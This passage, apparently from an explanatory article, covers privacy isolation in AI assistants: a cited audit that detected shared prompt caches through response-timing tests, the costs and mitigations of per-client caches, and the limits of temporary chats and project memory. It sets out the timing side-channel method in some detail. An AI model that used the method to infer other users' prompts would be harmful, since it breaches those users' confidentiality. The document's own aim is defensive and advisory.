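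Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services were exposed. They sent prompts from one account, then sent prompts with the same beginning from another account and timed the replies. They compared these times with those for new random prompts, which couldn't already be in a cache. To decide whether the two sets of times really differed, they used a standard statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

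$$D = \max_t \left| F_{\text{repeated}}(t) - F_{\text{new}}(t) \right|.$$

$F(t)$ is the share of replies that began within time $t$. A gap too large to be due to chance shows that the service cached the first account's prompts and shared the results with the second.

Researchers detected prompt caching at 8 of the 17 providers they audited. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. The researchers controlled both accounts in the audit, so they demonstrated the leak but did not show that anyone had used it to spy on another customer. They informed the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between customers.

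OpenAI has since stated in its documentation that organisations don't share prompt caches. According to Anthropic's documentation, its service began separating caches more narrowly in February 2026, by *workspace*, a subdivision of a customer's account.

These changes don't automatically separate North from South, because both firms use the assistant through the same software company. If that company has a single account with the model provider, the provider treats Ana and Ben as the same customer. If the provider separates caches by workspace, the company can give each client its own workspace. If the company runs the model itself with vLLM, a widely used open-source program, it can attach an extra value called a *salt* to each request, and only requests with the same salt share cached results.

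The company should also withhold cache figures from its users. Many providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, and if the assistant displayed that number, Ana wouldn't need to measure anything.

### What separate caches cost

Caching is most useful for text that every prompt contains. Suppose the assistant's instructions take up 4,000 tokens and each client has 100 users. Each user makes 20 calls, close enough together that nothing in the cache expires. The provider processes the following number of instruction tokens:

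| Cache | Instruction tokens processed | Who could detect Ben's prompts by timing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000,000 | Nobody |
| One per user | 800,000 | Nobody else |
| One per client | 8,000 | Ben's colleagues at South |
| One for everybody | 4,000 | Any user of the assistant |

Giving each user a separate cache requires processing 200 times as many instruction tokens as sharing one cache, but it still avoids 95% of the processing needed without a cache. Most of the benefit comes from each user's own repeated calls, because the software resends the whole conversation with every call. Separate caches help less when someone makes only a single short request, because there is no earlier call to reuse.

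The operator can avoid most of this cost. The instructions are the same for everyone and contain no client's data, so sharing their cached results reveals nothing about Ben. Ordinary code can place them first and insert the user's identifier directly after them. Ana's and Ben's prompts then match only as far as the identifier, so the service can't reuse one user's cached results for the other beyond that point. This works only if Ana can't remove the identifier or send prompts to the model directly, and if the shared part contains nothing private. If the instructions include today's list of South's suppliers, users could detect a change to that list.

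For the accounts assistant, a reasonable minimum is a separate cache for each client, with shared instructions. Payroll staff should have their own caches, because a colleague at the same firm is more likely than an outsider to have a document worth testing.

### Temporary chats and project-only memory

People also want to keep some of their own sessions apart. Ana might ask an assistant about a medical problem on Monday and share her screen with colleagues on Tuesday. The test for Ana's and Ben's sessions also applies to two of Ana's own, but her settings now determine what the system shares between them on purpose.

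A *temporary chat* is a conversation that the assistant leaves out of its memory and the visible history. OpenAI has said in its help pages that ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories and aren't used for training, though the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic likewise leaves Claude's incognito chats out of memory and the chat history. When Google introduced temporary chats in Gemini in August 2025, it promised not to use them for personalisation or training and to keep them for no more than 72 hours.

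These promises cover what later conversations can use. They don't mean that the chat is deleted immediately or that the assistant's actions during it are undone. If Ana has the assistant send an email or save a file to her company's drive, the email and the file remain, and a later session may read them.

*Project-only memory*, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in August 2025, lets conversations in a project draw on one another but not on memories saved elsewhere. Chats outside the project can't draw on those inside it. Claude also keeps a separate memory for each project. If Ana has one project for payroll and another for suppliers, a salary she mentions in the first shouldn't influence an answer in the second.

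Projects are a weaker boundary than separate accounts. Both of Ana's projects run under her login and may connect to the same mailbox and file storage. An assistant that can't recall a salary from the payroll project could still find it by searching her email.

Ana can check the settings by mentioning an invented supplier in one project and asking about it in the other, first with connected services off and then with them on. She should also swap the projects and test again, and repeat both tests after major updates, because companies often change how these features work.
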